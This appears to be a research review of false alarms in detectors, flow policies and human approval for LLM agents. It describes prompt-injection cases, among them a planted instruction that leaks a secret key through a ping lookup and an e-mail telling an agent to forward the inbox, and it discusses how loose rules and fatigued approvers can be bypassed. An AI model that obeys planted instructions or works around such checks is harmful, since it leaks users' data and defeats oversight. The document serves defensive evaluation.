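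*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured false alarms and traced their causes in detectors that scan tool outputs for prompt injections. AgentDojo supplies the correct tool calls for its 97 user tasks. Liu ran these calls without a language model or an attacker, so all 339 outputs were harmless and every alarm was false.

| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks with a flagged output |
|---|---|---|
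| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but would have stopped fewer tasks, because its false alarms were concentrated in fewer tasks. A tester therefore can't work out the false-alarm rate per run from the rate per call, and has to measure both.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the usefulness lost to flow control grows with the number of tool calls in a task. A benchmark of short tasks may therefore understate how much a policy would disrupt longer workflows.

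### Choosing the legitimate runs

A good test pairs each attacked task with a legitimate one that is otherwise the same, like the benign twins in the IntentFlow tests. If the policy flags both, it is reacting to something they share rather than to the violation. Some benchmarks have no legitimate tasks. Shim and colleagues' benchmark had none, so they wrote 105 by turning its attacks into harmless requests, such as requests for general advice.

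False-alarm rates need to be measured on ordinary work rather than on runs in which an agent resists an attack. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose false-alarm rate was originally measured on sessions with poisoned memory in which the agent leaked nothing. In a follow-up study, 13 models did the ordinary task of recalling relevant information from memory and e-mailing a status update to the team. The detector flagged 41.2% of the 4,160 sessions. It raised an alarm whenever an agent consulted its memory before sending the e-mail, which is a sensible way to do the task.

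Ordinary runs can also be too easy, so a test needs some legitimate runs that resemble violations, such as an invitation to nine staff addresses or a finance director's request to send unpublished figures to an auditor. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a simple classifier on agents' tool calls. It flagged 11.8% of the ordinary legitimate runs and 38.7% of those designed to look suspicious. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found a similar problem in injection detectors, which had high F1 scores on standard test data but rated some harmless texts with security vocabulary as almost certainly attacks.

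The test should include workflows that nobody used when writing or tuning the policy. To simulate new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name from their classifier. Its false-alarm rate on a mix of ordinary and suspicious-looking runs rose from 19.2% to 65.7%.

The false-alarm rate of a detector that needs no training can vary as much between benchmarks. When the same researchers ran AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it flagged 3.8% of the legitimate runs in AgentDojo but 31.3% of those in AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark that includes the suspicious-looking runs. Neither figure is much help in predicting the rate on other workflows.

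### When real violations are rare

Precision falls as violations become rarer. Stefan Axelsson warned of this in a 2000 paper on the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still does not know clearly how low the false-alarm rate needs to be.

The answer follows from three numbers. If π is the share of runs with a violation, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

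$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose an organization's agents complete 10,000 runs, 10 of which are compromised. AScope and AlignmentCheck both had a recall of 98.6% in Cai and colleagues' comparison, so either would probably catch all ten. Their false-alarm rates were 22.7% and 9.8%, respectively, which would produce about 2,270 and 980 false alarms across the 9,990 legitimate runs. If each takes five minutes to review, the false alarms would require about 189 hours of work with AScope or 82 with AlignmentCheck.

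For half the alarms to be real, there must be as many false alarms as true ones:

$$F = \frac{\pi R}{1-\pi} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.986}{0.999} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The policy could then flag only about one in 1,000 legitimate runs. The table shows other rates with the same recall and ten compromised runs.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 22.7% | 2,268 | 0.4% |
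| 9.8% | 979 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 91% |

The first two rates come from failed attacks, so the rates for everyday work may be lower. In Abbasi and colleagues' AgentDojo test with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 6.3% of failed attacks and 3.8% of runs without an attack. Its recall was 88.3%. Even a 3.8% rate would mean about 380 false alarms for nine real cases.

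This problem is hard to see in most benchmarks because they contain so many attacks. AScope's precision would be 0.4% in the example, but it was 77.8% in Cai and colleagues' comparison because about 45% of the runs there were compromised. Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven published detector evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share.

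F1 has the same weakness, since it is calculated from precision. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked run a higher score than a random legitimate one. It doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't show how many alarms will be false. Abbasi and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one.

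A detector can also score well on an attack-heavy benchmark by recognizing the benchmark's own wording. Abbasi and colleagues found at least one of five fixed attack phrases in 99.6% of the compromised AgentDojo runs they used and in none of the legitimate ones. A rule that searched for these phrases would raise no false alarms on these runs, but it would flag a security team whose e-mails quoted them.

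Benchmarks also tend to have too few legitimate runs to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. If a policy flags none of *n* independent legitimate runs, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/*n*. A policy that flags none of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks could therefore still have a rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take around 3,000 legitimate runs with no false alarms.

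Larger percentages are uncertain too. Liu gives a 95% interval of 60% to 78% for the share of tasks that ProtectAI v2 would stop. Adding new tasks would narrow such an interval more than repeating the same 97 many times, because a policy that wrongly blocks a task once will probably block it again. For this reason, Abbasi and colleagues resampled whole tasks rather than individual runs when they calculated intervals for AgentDojo.

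### The 94 halts in the Maat tests

Someone has to read the alarms, preferably every one in a sample, to find out what went wrong, because the false-alarm rate doesn't explain it. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, did this for her own system and had to withdraw some of its published results.

Maat checks the messages that agents in a workflow send each other. It uses ordinary code to compare each message with a contract covering terms such as price limits, approved parties and required fields. If a message breaks the contract, Maat can halt the workflow. Elina tested it on six simulated workflows with errors planted in their data. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

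The first version of the paper reported that Maat improved the results in all six workflows. But in three of them, the scoring program counted any early halt as a prevented error, so a false alarm that stopped correct work received full marks.

Elina then read all 94 halts. In 45 cases, Maat had stopped a planted error, and in 13 it had stopped an error that nobody had planted, such as a deal whose total didn't match its items. One halt was a legitimate request for help from an agent that couldn't determine an insurance payout. The other 35, or 37%, were false alarms on correct output.

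The table also shows how Maat changed the quality scores. In the last column, a halt counts as a failure unless Elina could trace it to a verified error.

| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change first reported | Change with untraced halts as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +12.4% | −60.8% |
| Business sales and invoicing | 20 | 8 | +26.5% | −15.9% |
| Health insurance claims | 22 | 6 | +2.9% | −21.1% |
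| Software development | 7 | 3 | +3.8% | −23.1% |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.7% | +8.3% |
| Business process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |

Maat's precision was 63%, meaning that 37% of its alarms were false. Maat could halt 174 of the test runs, and false alarms stopped one in five of those.

All 35 came from faults in the checking software and not from the agents:

- **22 halts:** Maat tightens its checks after repeated failures, but it carried the failure record over from earlier trials. Later trials therefore got the strictest checks, which require a record of where data came from. The agents had attached this record to individual fields and items, but Maat looked for it only at the top level of the message.
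- **8 halts:** Maat treated a correct empty answer as missing information, for example when a patient had no known allergies.
- **4 halts:** An agent correctly refused an insurance claim, and Maat compared the payment of zero euros with the amount due on a valid claim.
- **1 halt:** Maat read the number of transactions in each country as a tax rate.

The first item shows why testers should reset a checker between runs. It also makes the 37% hard to generalize. A standard 95% interval runs from 28% to 47%, but that interval assumes the alarms were independent, and 22 of them had the same cause. Fixing that fault would have removed almost two thirds of the false alarms. Elina reports that she has since fixed the faults and checked the repairs on saved outputs, but not yet in new runs.

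A rule that never raises an alarm can't be tested by reading alarms alone. Elina lists several reasons, besides correct work by the agent, why a rule might not raise one: the test may never create the error, an earlier alarm may stop the run first, the agent may correct the error itself, or the rule may read the wrong field. To tell these apart, a tester can trigger each rule on purpose and read a sample of the runs that raised no alarm. Maat also has a mode that logs alarms without halting the run, which would reveal any alarms that an earlier halt would have prevented.

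### Permission given in ordinary words

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, traced false alarms in a system where each one could cost money. The company providing an agent deposits funds to back a set of promises, such as that the agent will e-mail only people on a certain list. If a user reports a violation, software checks the record of the run, and the user gets a payout if it shows that the agent broke the promise.

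The researchers tested the checks on AgentDojo, on the customer-service benchmark τ³-bench and on ClawsBench, which simulates workplace services. In the final setup, the checks flagged 22 of the 298 runs that contained no violation, a false-alarm rate of 7.4%.

In 15 of the 22, all from AgentDojo, the user had authorized the recipient in free text. One user asked the agent to send hotel details to their wife and typed her address into the request. The check flagged the e-mail because the list of permitted recipients came only from structured fields in the benchmark's data. In two AgentDojo runs with false alarms, the check also caught a real mistake by the agent, such as sending money to the placeholder "UNKNOWN_IBAN", so dropping the check would lose those detections.

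Hua and colleagues attribute the other seven to ambiguous policies. Three involved a rule in ClawsBench that an agent should change its strategy after more than three identical calls. The rule is meant to stop agents that are stuck in a loop, but the check counted every identical request:

- One agent reread a list of labels while it was creating labels and tagging messages.
- Another reread a document several times before and after editing it.
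- A third listed the same files four times although nothing had changed in between.

The first two had a reason to check the data again, because their own work had changed it. The third is closer to what the rule was written to catch.

Some of these alarms may not have been false. Three language models decided by majority vote which runs contained a violation. Two people also reviewed 30 of the ClawsBench runs and agreed on five violations, including the repeated rereading of the document. The models had found only one of the five. Reviewers can also be wrong, so it helps to have two people judge the same sample separately and to report how often they agree.

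The researchers also changed the software around the agents to keep better records. In τ³-bench, they added a step in which the user approves the exact call, and they added promises that use the record of that approval. The checks then caught 62.6% of the runs with violations for one model, up from 16.3%, and 57.6% for another, up from 19.2%. There was still only one false alarm in 53 runs without a violation. In ClawsBench, they recorded more about each call but kept the promises the same. False alarms rose from three to five, and the checks caught no additional violations. Better records helped when a rule depended on what the user had approved, but not when the rule was too literal.

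### Matching the repair to the cause

The two audits found 57 false alarms in total. The table sorts them by cause, with the number of cases in brackets. The table omits one because it was a coding error that confused transaction counts with tax rates.

| Cause | Visible sign | Repair | Detection the repair may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing authorization (37) | The user's permission or the data's origin appears in the run, but not where the rule looks | Record it in a structured form, or let the rule read it where it is | An attacker may plant a false approval in the newly trusted place |
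| Labels too broad (0) | The alarm stops when the tester removes a source that the output didn't need | Label smaller pieces of data, or drop labels from inputs that had no influence | A leak passes if the software overlooks a real influence |
| Rule stricter than its purpose (13) | The same harmless pattern keeps raising alarms, such as an empty allergy list | Add the missing condition, for example by counting repeated calls only if nothing has changed | An agent in a loop that makes small changes each time escapes the rule |
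| Outdated expected value (4) | The output is correct for the case, but the stored value belongs to another case or an earlier date | Calculate the value from current records | Someone who can change those records can make a wrong value pass |
| Disagreement over what counts as a violation (2) | Careful reviewers reach different verdicts on the same run | Decide the question in the written policy and relabel the test runs | A narrower definition leaves some harmful runs outside the policy |

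The first row includes the 22 halts in which Maat didn't read the agents' records of where data came from. Those records don't grant permission, but the fault is similar to the one with the typed addresses, since in both cases the check didn't read available evidence. Dai and colleagues describe the same cause in SafeFlow, which may hold back a legitimate message if the workflow supplies no data about who authorized it.

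Neither Maat nor the insurance checks track labels through a language model, so label creep couldn't arise, and the zero for broad labels doesn't show that it is rare. *Sightline* tested a fix for systems that do track labels this way, keeping only the labels of inputs that seemed to influence a tool call. On an agent running on Qwen3-8B, this removed half of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Despite these misses, no attack got past a policy based on integrity labels.

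Removing the flow rules lets agents complete more tasks but also lets more attacks succeed. In tests of *APPA* on a benchmark of attacks, agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of their tasks with the rules on, and none of 720 attacks succeeded. With the rules off, agents completed at least 90% of their tasks, but between 30.0% and 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

Papers define false alarms differently, and the definition needs settling before anyone counts them because it can change the rate even when the policy stays the same. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), which tests auditors that approve or block an agent's next action, counts a block as false if the action doesn't advance the planted attack, even if it breaks some other rule. *Ghost in the Agent* defines a violation as an unsafe action in some benchmarks, but in TaintBench as a flow of untrusted data to a sink, whether or not it does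 harm. If an agent deletes the wrong folder by its own mistake, an alarm is correct under the unsafe-action definition and false under TaintBench's.

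## Fitting a policy to many workflows and handling undecided cases

Some false alarms remain even when the checker works correctly and everyone agrees on what counts as a violation, because the same flow can be right in one task and wrong in another.

### Why labels and destinations aren't enough

Suppose a payroll clerk asks an agent to send the company's salary file to Northgate, the outside firm that pays the staff. Later, the clerk asks it to send Northgate a question about an invoice, and the agent attaches the salary file again. The second disclosure is unnecessary, but both messages send the same data to the same address.

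Let *s*(*r*) be what a rule can see of a run *r*, here the label of the data and its destination, and let *d* be the rule's decision. For the two runs,

$$s(r_1) = s(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(s(r_1)) = d(s(r_2)).$$

A rule that treats both cases the same way is wrong about one of them. If 100 messages a year fit this pattern and two are mistakes, a rule that allows the pattern misses both mistakes, and a rule that blocks it wrongly blocks the other 98 messages. Telling the cases apart requires more information. Contextual integrity, which evaluates a flow by the norms of its setting, suggests what information to add.

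| Added information | Cases it separates | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the task | The payroll run and the invoice question, both sent to Northgate | The user, or the workflow's owner if the workflow has only one job |
| Recipient's relation to the company | Northgate and a recruiter who asks about pay | The department that keeps the list of suppliers |
| Explicit request | A file the user asked the agent to send and one the agent added | The user |

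None of these is enough alone. The supplier list may still include a firm whose contract has ended, and a user can ask for something the company forbids.

Phone apps avoid much of this problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance. An agent's task is given in ordinary language and can change during the work. A person or a model has to turn that language into rules.

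### Universal rules and defaults by tool type

The easiest policy to write is a single rule for every tool and task. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) tested two such rules in *Contextual Agent Security*, using a Gemini 1.5 Pro agent and 20 file and e-mail tasks. They also planted an e-mail in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Forwarding these messages was right if the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent e-mails, but wrong if the user had only asked it to sort the mail.

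| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked the wrong forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Block every change | 0.0 | yes |
| Generated for each request | 12.0 | yes |

The strict rule prevented every task from being completed because each one had to write something. Universal rules about labels block fewer tasks, but the ones in *SPA* still nearly halved the number completed. A mistake in a universal rule also affects every workflow, although a short list of rules is easier to review.

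A developer can instead sort the tools into a few types and give each type a default rule. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) turn Costa and colleagues' checks into such defaults. Tools with important effects need a trusted context, tools that send data out follow either that rule or the reader-set check, and other tools may always run. The developer makes one decision per tool. With GPT-5, a simple agent under these defaults completed 43.4% of AgentDojo's tasks without breaking a rule, and 72.3% if a person approved every call that broke one.

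The researchers also sorted the 12 tools of a web-browsing agent for WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They counted clicking and typing as having important effects, but not scrolling or hovering. Attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted an agent that followed the defaults and hid untrusted text from its planner. However, the user's only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which don't require the agent to read what strangers wrote.

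The default offers no protection if the developer misclassifies a tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that used this gap. A planted instruction made the agent read a secret key and ping a domain name that contained it. To look up the domain name, the computer sent it, including the key, to the attacker's server.

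### Rules written by hand

Handwritten rules can be more specific, because they can set conditions on individual arguments of a tool call. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) presents a language for such rules. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". Rules that forbid a call take priority over those that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions.

On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, human-written rules stopped every attack, while GPT-4o's rules let 3.9% succeed. Most of the model's failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The people had an advantage because they could use their knowledge of which tools to trust.

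Writing policies takes more work as the number of tasks grows. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy for an agent that sends the public parts of a private report to Alice, at most once and only at an address obtained from a particular directory lookup. The policy for this one task took 37 lines of declarations, plus 79 lines of code to connect the tools. In tests with planted instructions, an agent running on Qwen sent out the raw report in 15 of 20 runs without the policy, and never with it. When there were no attacks, the agent completed all five of its deliveries with or without the policy.

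Even so, the first version of the policy had a gap. It required the message to be public but didn't require the text to come from the step that removes the private fields, so the agent could have sent Alice unrelated public text. No attack in the live tests exploited the gap, but the old policy allowed five improper calls when the researchers replayed the calls the agents had proposed. An added rule stopped all five. The monitor couldn't have found the gap by itself because it enforces only declared requirements.

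*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same point about Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. Mistakes can also make a policy too strict. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic changes to policies, 22 made legitimate work impossible, five permitted too much and two did both. The changes were mechanical, so the proportions don't show which mistakes people make most often.

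### Rules generated from each request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for every request. The model is given the request, the tools' documentation and facts the developer considers trustworthy, such as folder names and the addresses in the user's mailbox. It isn't given the contents of e-mails or files, so instructions planted there can't change the policy. The policy lists, for each tool, whether the agent may use that tool, under what conditions and why. Ordinary code then checks every call against the policy.

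For a request to answer urgent work e-mails, Conseca's policy let the agent send mail only from Alice, to addresses containing "@work.com" and with "urgent" in the subject. It didn't let the agent delete anything. This policy fits the user's purpose much more closely than a universal rule would. Adding tools is also easy, and the e-mail tool and part of the file system took less than a day to add.

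But the example also shows how a generated rule can go wrong. If an urgent message has the subject "Server down", a normal reply would break the rule. The address pattern also doesn't mark where the address ends, so it would accept bob@work.com.example.net. Conseca can show the user each rule with its reason, so the user could correct both mistakes before the run, but few users would notice the second.

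Conseca matched the permissive rule's completion rate and blocked the inappropriate forwarding. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the researchers wrote the 20 tasks themselves and tested only one planted request. Like a fixed plan, Conseca also can't predict which actions a request will require when the request depends on text it hasn't seen, such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

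Progent handles such requests by updating the policy during the run. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an e-mail from Alice called "TODOs for the week":

1. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail.
2. The e-mail asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes three more tools. Because this adds permissions, it needs approval.
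3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, which is "alice". The model proposes to limit Slack messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow outgoing mail, that again needs approval. If the approver refuses, Progent blocks the e-mail and the agent goes on to post the summary.

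A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compares each new policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*. Progent applies the change without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

where *A* is the set of calls a policy allows. The result doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so a planted instruction can't quietly add a permission. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

However, the solver can't determine whether a new permission is right. Steps 2 and 4 both add permissions because of text in an e-mail, and the approver has to judge whether each addition is right. Removing permissions can also be harmful. After step 2, the agent may send Slack messages to anyone. If an attacker convinced the model that the user's Slack name was "eve", limiting the messages to "eve" would count as a reduction, and Progent would apply it automatically.

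With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the policies, attack success on AgentDojo depended on how Progent handled the updates.

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| Accept every update | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every added permission | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as they were without a defence. Their main result, the 1.0% attack success rate, shows that the model usually wrote sensible rules. It doesn't test the solver's guarantee, because Progent accepted every added permission in that setting. When other models wrote the rules, attack success stayed below 5%.

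An organization can also combine its own fixed rules with the generated ones. In Progent, the fixed rules apply first, and a generated rule can't permit a call that they forbid. The Progent paper also states that the combination never allows more than the fixed rules do, but the algorithm doesn't support this, because it lets the generated policy decide about any call the fixed rules don't mention. A company that never wants salary files to leave by e-mail therefore has to forbid this in its fixed rules.

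### When a revision disables a workflow

Whoever writes the rules will have to change them later. Giving an agent more permission risks new violations, and Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show that it can also stop legitimate work if permissions have a limited number of uses.

Suppose a policy lets an agent delete file A once and file B once. It lists the permission for B first, then the permission for A. For each call, the checker uses the first permission in the list that fits and hasn't been used up. A developer then widens the permission for B so that it covers either file.

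| Calls | Old policy: B once, then A once | New policy: A or B once, then A once |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | both run | both run |
| Delete A, then B | both run | A runs, the checker blocks B |
| Delete A twice | the checker blocks the second call | both run |

Under the new policy, deleting A first uses up the wider permission, so no permission is left to delete B. The revision blocks a legitimate workflow and lets the agent delete A twice. A developer who tried only the first row would see no problem. Comparing the calls that each policy permits at the start would also show no difference, because both allow one deletion of A and one of B.

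Agenra's check tracks the remaining permissions by trying to pair the states of the old policy with states of the new one. The two starting states must form a pair. For every pair, the new policy must allow each call that the old one allows, and the states after that call must also form a pair.

In the example, each policy starts with one use of each permission, written (1, 1). After the agent deletes A, the old policy is at (1, 0) and the new one at (0, 1). The old policy then allows the deletion of B, but the new one doesn't. The pairing fails at this second call, which shows the developer that the new policy blocks a deletion the old one allowed.

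The researchers tested the check on 51 revisions they wrote. It approved all 21 that preserved every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that didn't, taking about a tenth of a second per revision. It also approved a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised its agent's quota of free messages from five to ten. In other cases, the check may fail to approve a harmless revision. It also assumes that the agent makes one call at a time and that the tools return the same results under the original and revised policies.

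A revised policy can allow every old workflow and still be unsafe. If the policy for Alice's report allowed two messages instead of one, every old workflow would still run, but the agent could send the report twice. A developer therefore also needs to test that the new policy blocks the actions it should still forbid.

### Blocking a call or returning the reason

Under any policy, some calls will break a rule even though they may be legitimate. SPA ends the request when this happens. This is safe and simple, but every false alarm stops a whole task.

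When Progent or Conseca blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so that the agent can try something else. Progent's standard message also repeats the user's task. If the agent has proposed Slack messages to the wrong person, it can correct the name and finish. Conseca's prototype stops after ten failures in a row.

An explanation can also help an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. If the rule is a loose pattern or another model's judgment, the agent may keep trying and find a version that passes. This doesn't work against an exact rule, such as a list with one permitted recipient, because the agent can only get through by complying.

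### Planning around the rules

Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, knows the rules before it acts. It builds on FIDES, which hides untrusted text in variables but doesn't tell the planner what the policy forbids. Prudentia adds three things:

- The planner sees the label of its own context and the rule for each tool.
- Before it reads a hidden text, it has to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it intends to make afterwards.
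- It can ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the context trusted.

Suppose a harmless e-mail lists ten jobs, each of which needs a tool call with important effects. If the agent reads the e-mail without the user's endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve all ten calls. If the user endorses the e-mail first, no further approvals are needed. In another task, the user wanted a summary of some appointments and a link from an e-mail. Prudentia read the texts without asking because it only had to show the user the results.

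To measure how much an agent depends on people, Kolluri and colleagues count the calls in a run τ that break a rule, *v*(τ). They assume that a person would approve each of them, and define two measures over *n* tasks without attacks:

$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i\,:\,\tau_i \text{ succeeds}} v(\tau_i), \qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \tau_i \text{ succeeds and } v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|.$$

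The first measure counts all requests to a person (the "human in the loop", or HITL) in successful runs. The second, TCR@*k*, is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* requests each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any requests.

They argue that earlier tests compared agents under different approval conditions. FIDES was tested with no approvals allowed, while the unprotected agent could make any call, as if a person had approved each one. In their own comparison on AgentDojo, the basic agent asks for approval before every call with important effects, and the others ask only when a call breaks a rule.

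| Model and agent | No requests | At most one request per task | Any number of requests | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 28.0% | 63.1% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, basic with label checks | 38.4% | 66.6% | 72.2% | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 50.3% | 54.6% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 42.5% | 58.4% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5, basic | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5, basic with label checks | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
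| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5, Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia completed more tasks without help than the basic agent did with unlimited approvals. With GPT-4o, it needed more approval requests than FIDES, completed fewer tasks without them, and cost about twice as much per task. Planning around the rules therefore seems to require a capable model, and models newer than GPT-5 may do it better.

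The total number of requests leaves out failed runs, so an agent that fails at difficult tasks can have a low total. This may partly explain the 7.8 for FIDES with GPT-4o.

Endorsement makes security depend more heavily on a single answer from the user. If one of the ten jobs in the e-mail came from an attacker and the user overlooked it, the agent could carry it out without asking again. Ten separate requests would give the user a chance to notice the attacker's job, if the user was still reading them.

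### How people answer approval requests

Microsoft's rule for Teams, IntentFlow's confirmation setting and Prudentia all send doubtful calls to a person. Their results or guarantees depend on that person answering correctly.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier put the figure at 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such high approval rates to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

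A high approval rate doesn't prove this, because most commands are harmless and users should approve them. Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed testers dangerous commands. According to the developer blog Hyrax, the testers stopped 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

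If a policy flags a share *R* of violations and a person stops a share *h* of those, together they stop *R* × *h* of all violations. A policy with 90% recall would stop 90% of violations if it blocked everything it flagged. If it instead asked people who performed like Anthropic's testers, it would stop about 12%, and about 4.5% late in a long session. A benchmark that assumes people always answer correctly can therefore make "ask" look several times safer than it is.

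Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing manual review with its own classifier, and the test concerned commands in a coding tool. People might read more carefully if they received only two requests a week, about unusual payments or disclosures. The decline over a session suggests this. It also means that false alarms do a second kind of harm, because each unnecessary request makes the user less likely to stop the next real violation. The basic agent in Kolluri and colleagues' test with GPT-5 made about 52 requests over the whole benchmark, and Prudentia made about seven. If those requests all came in one session, the basic agent's user would reach the point where Anthropic's testers caught only one dangerous command in 20.

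Asking the user earlier may also help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Some of these users probably want the work done differently, but they seem to read the plans. Conseca or Progent could show the user its generated policy at the same point, so that one answer covers the whole task.

The approval request also has to include the information that the rule lacked. The payroll clerk would learn nothing new from "Send e-mail to Northgate?", since both messages go there. A useful prompt would show that the clerk asked only about an invoice and that the salary file is attached. Ordinary software should take these details from the clerk's original request and the actual tool call, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction might misdescribe the attachment.
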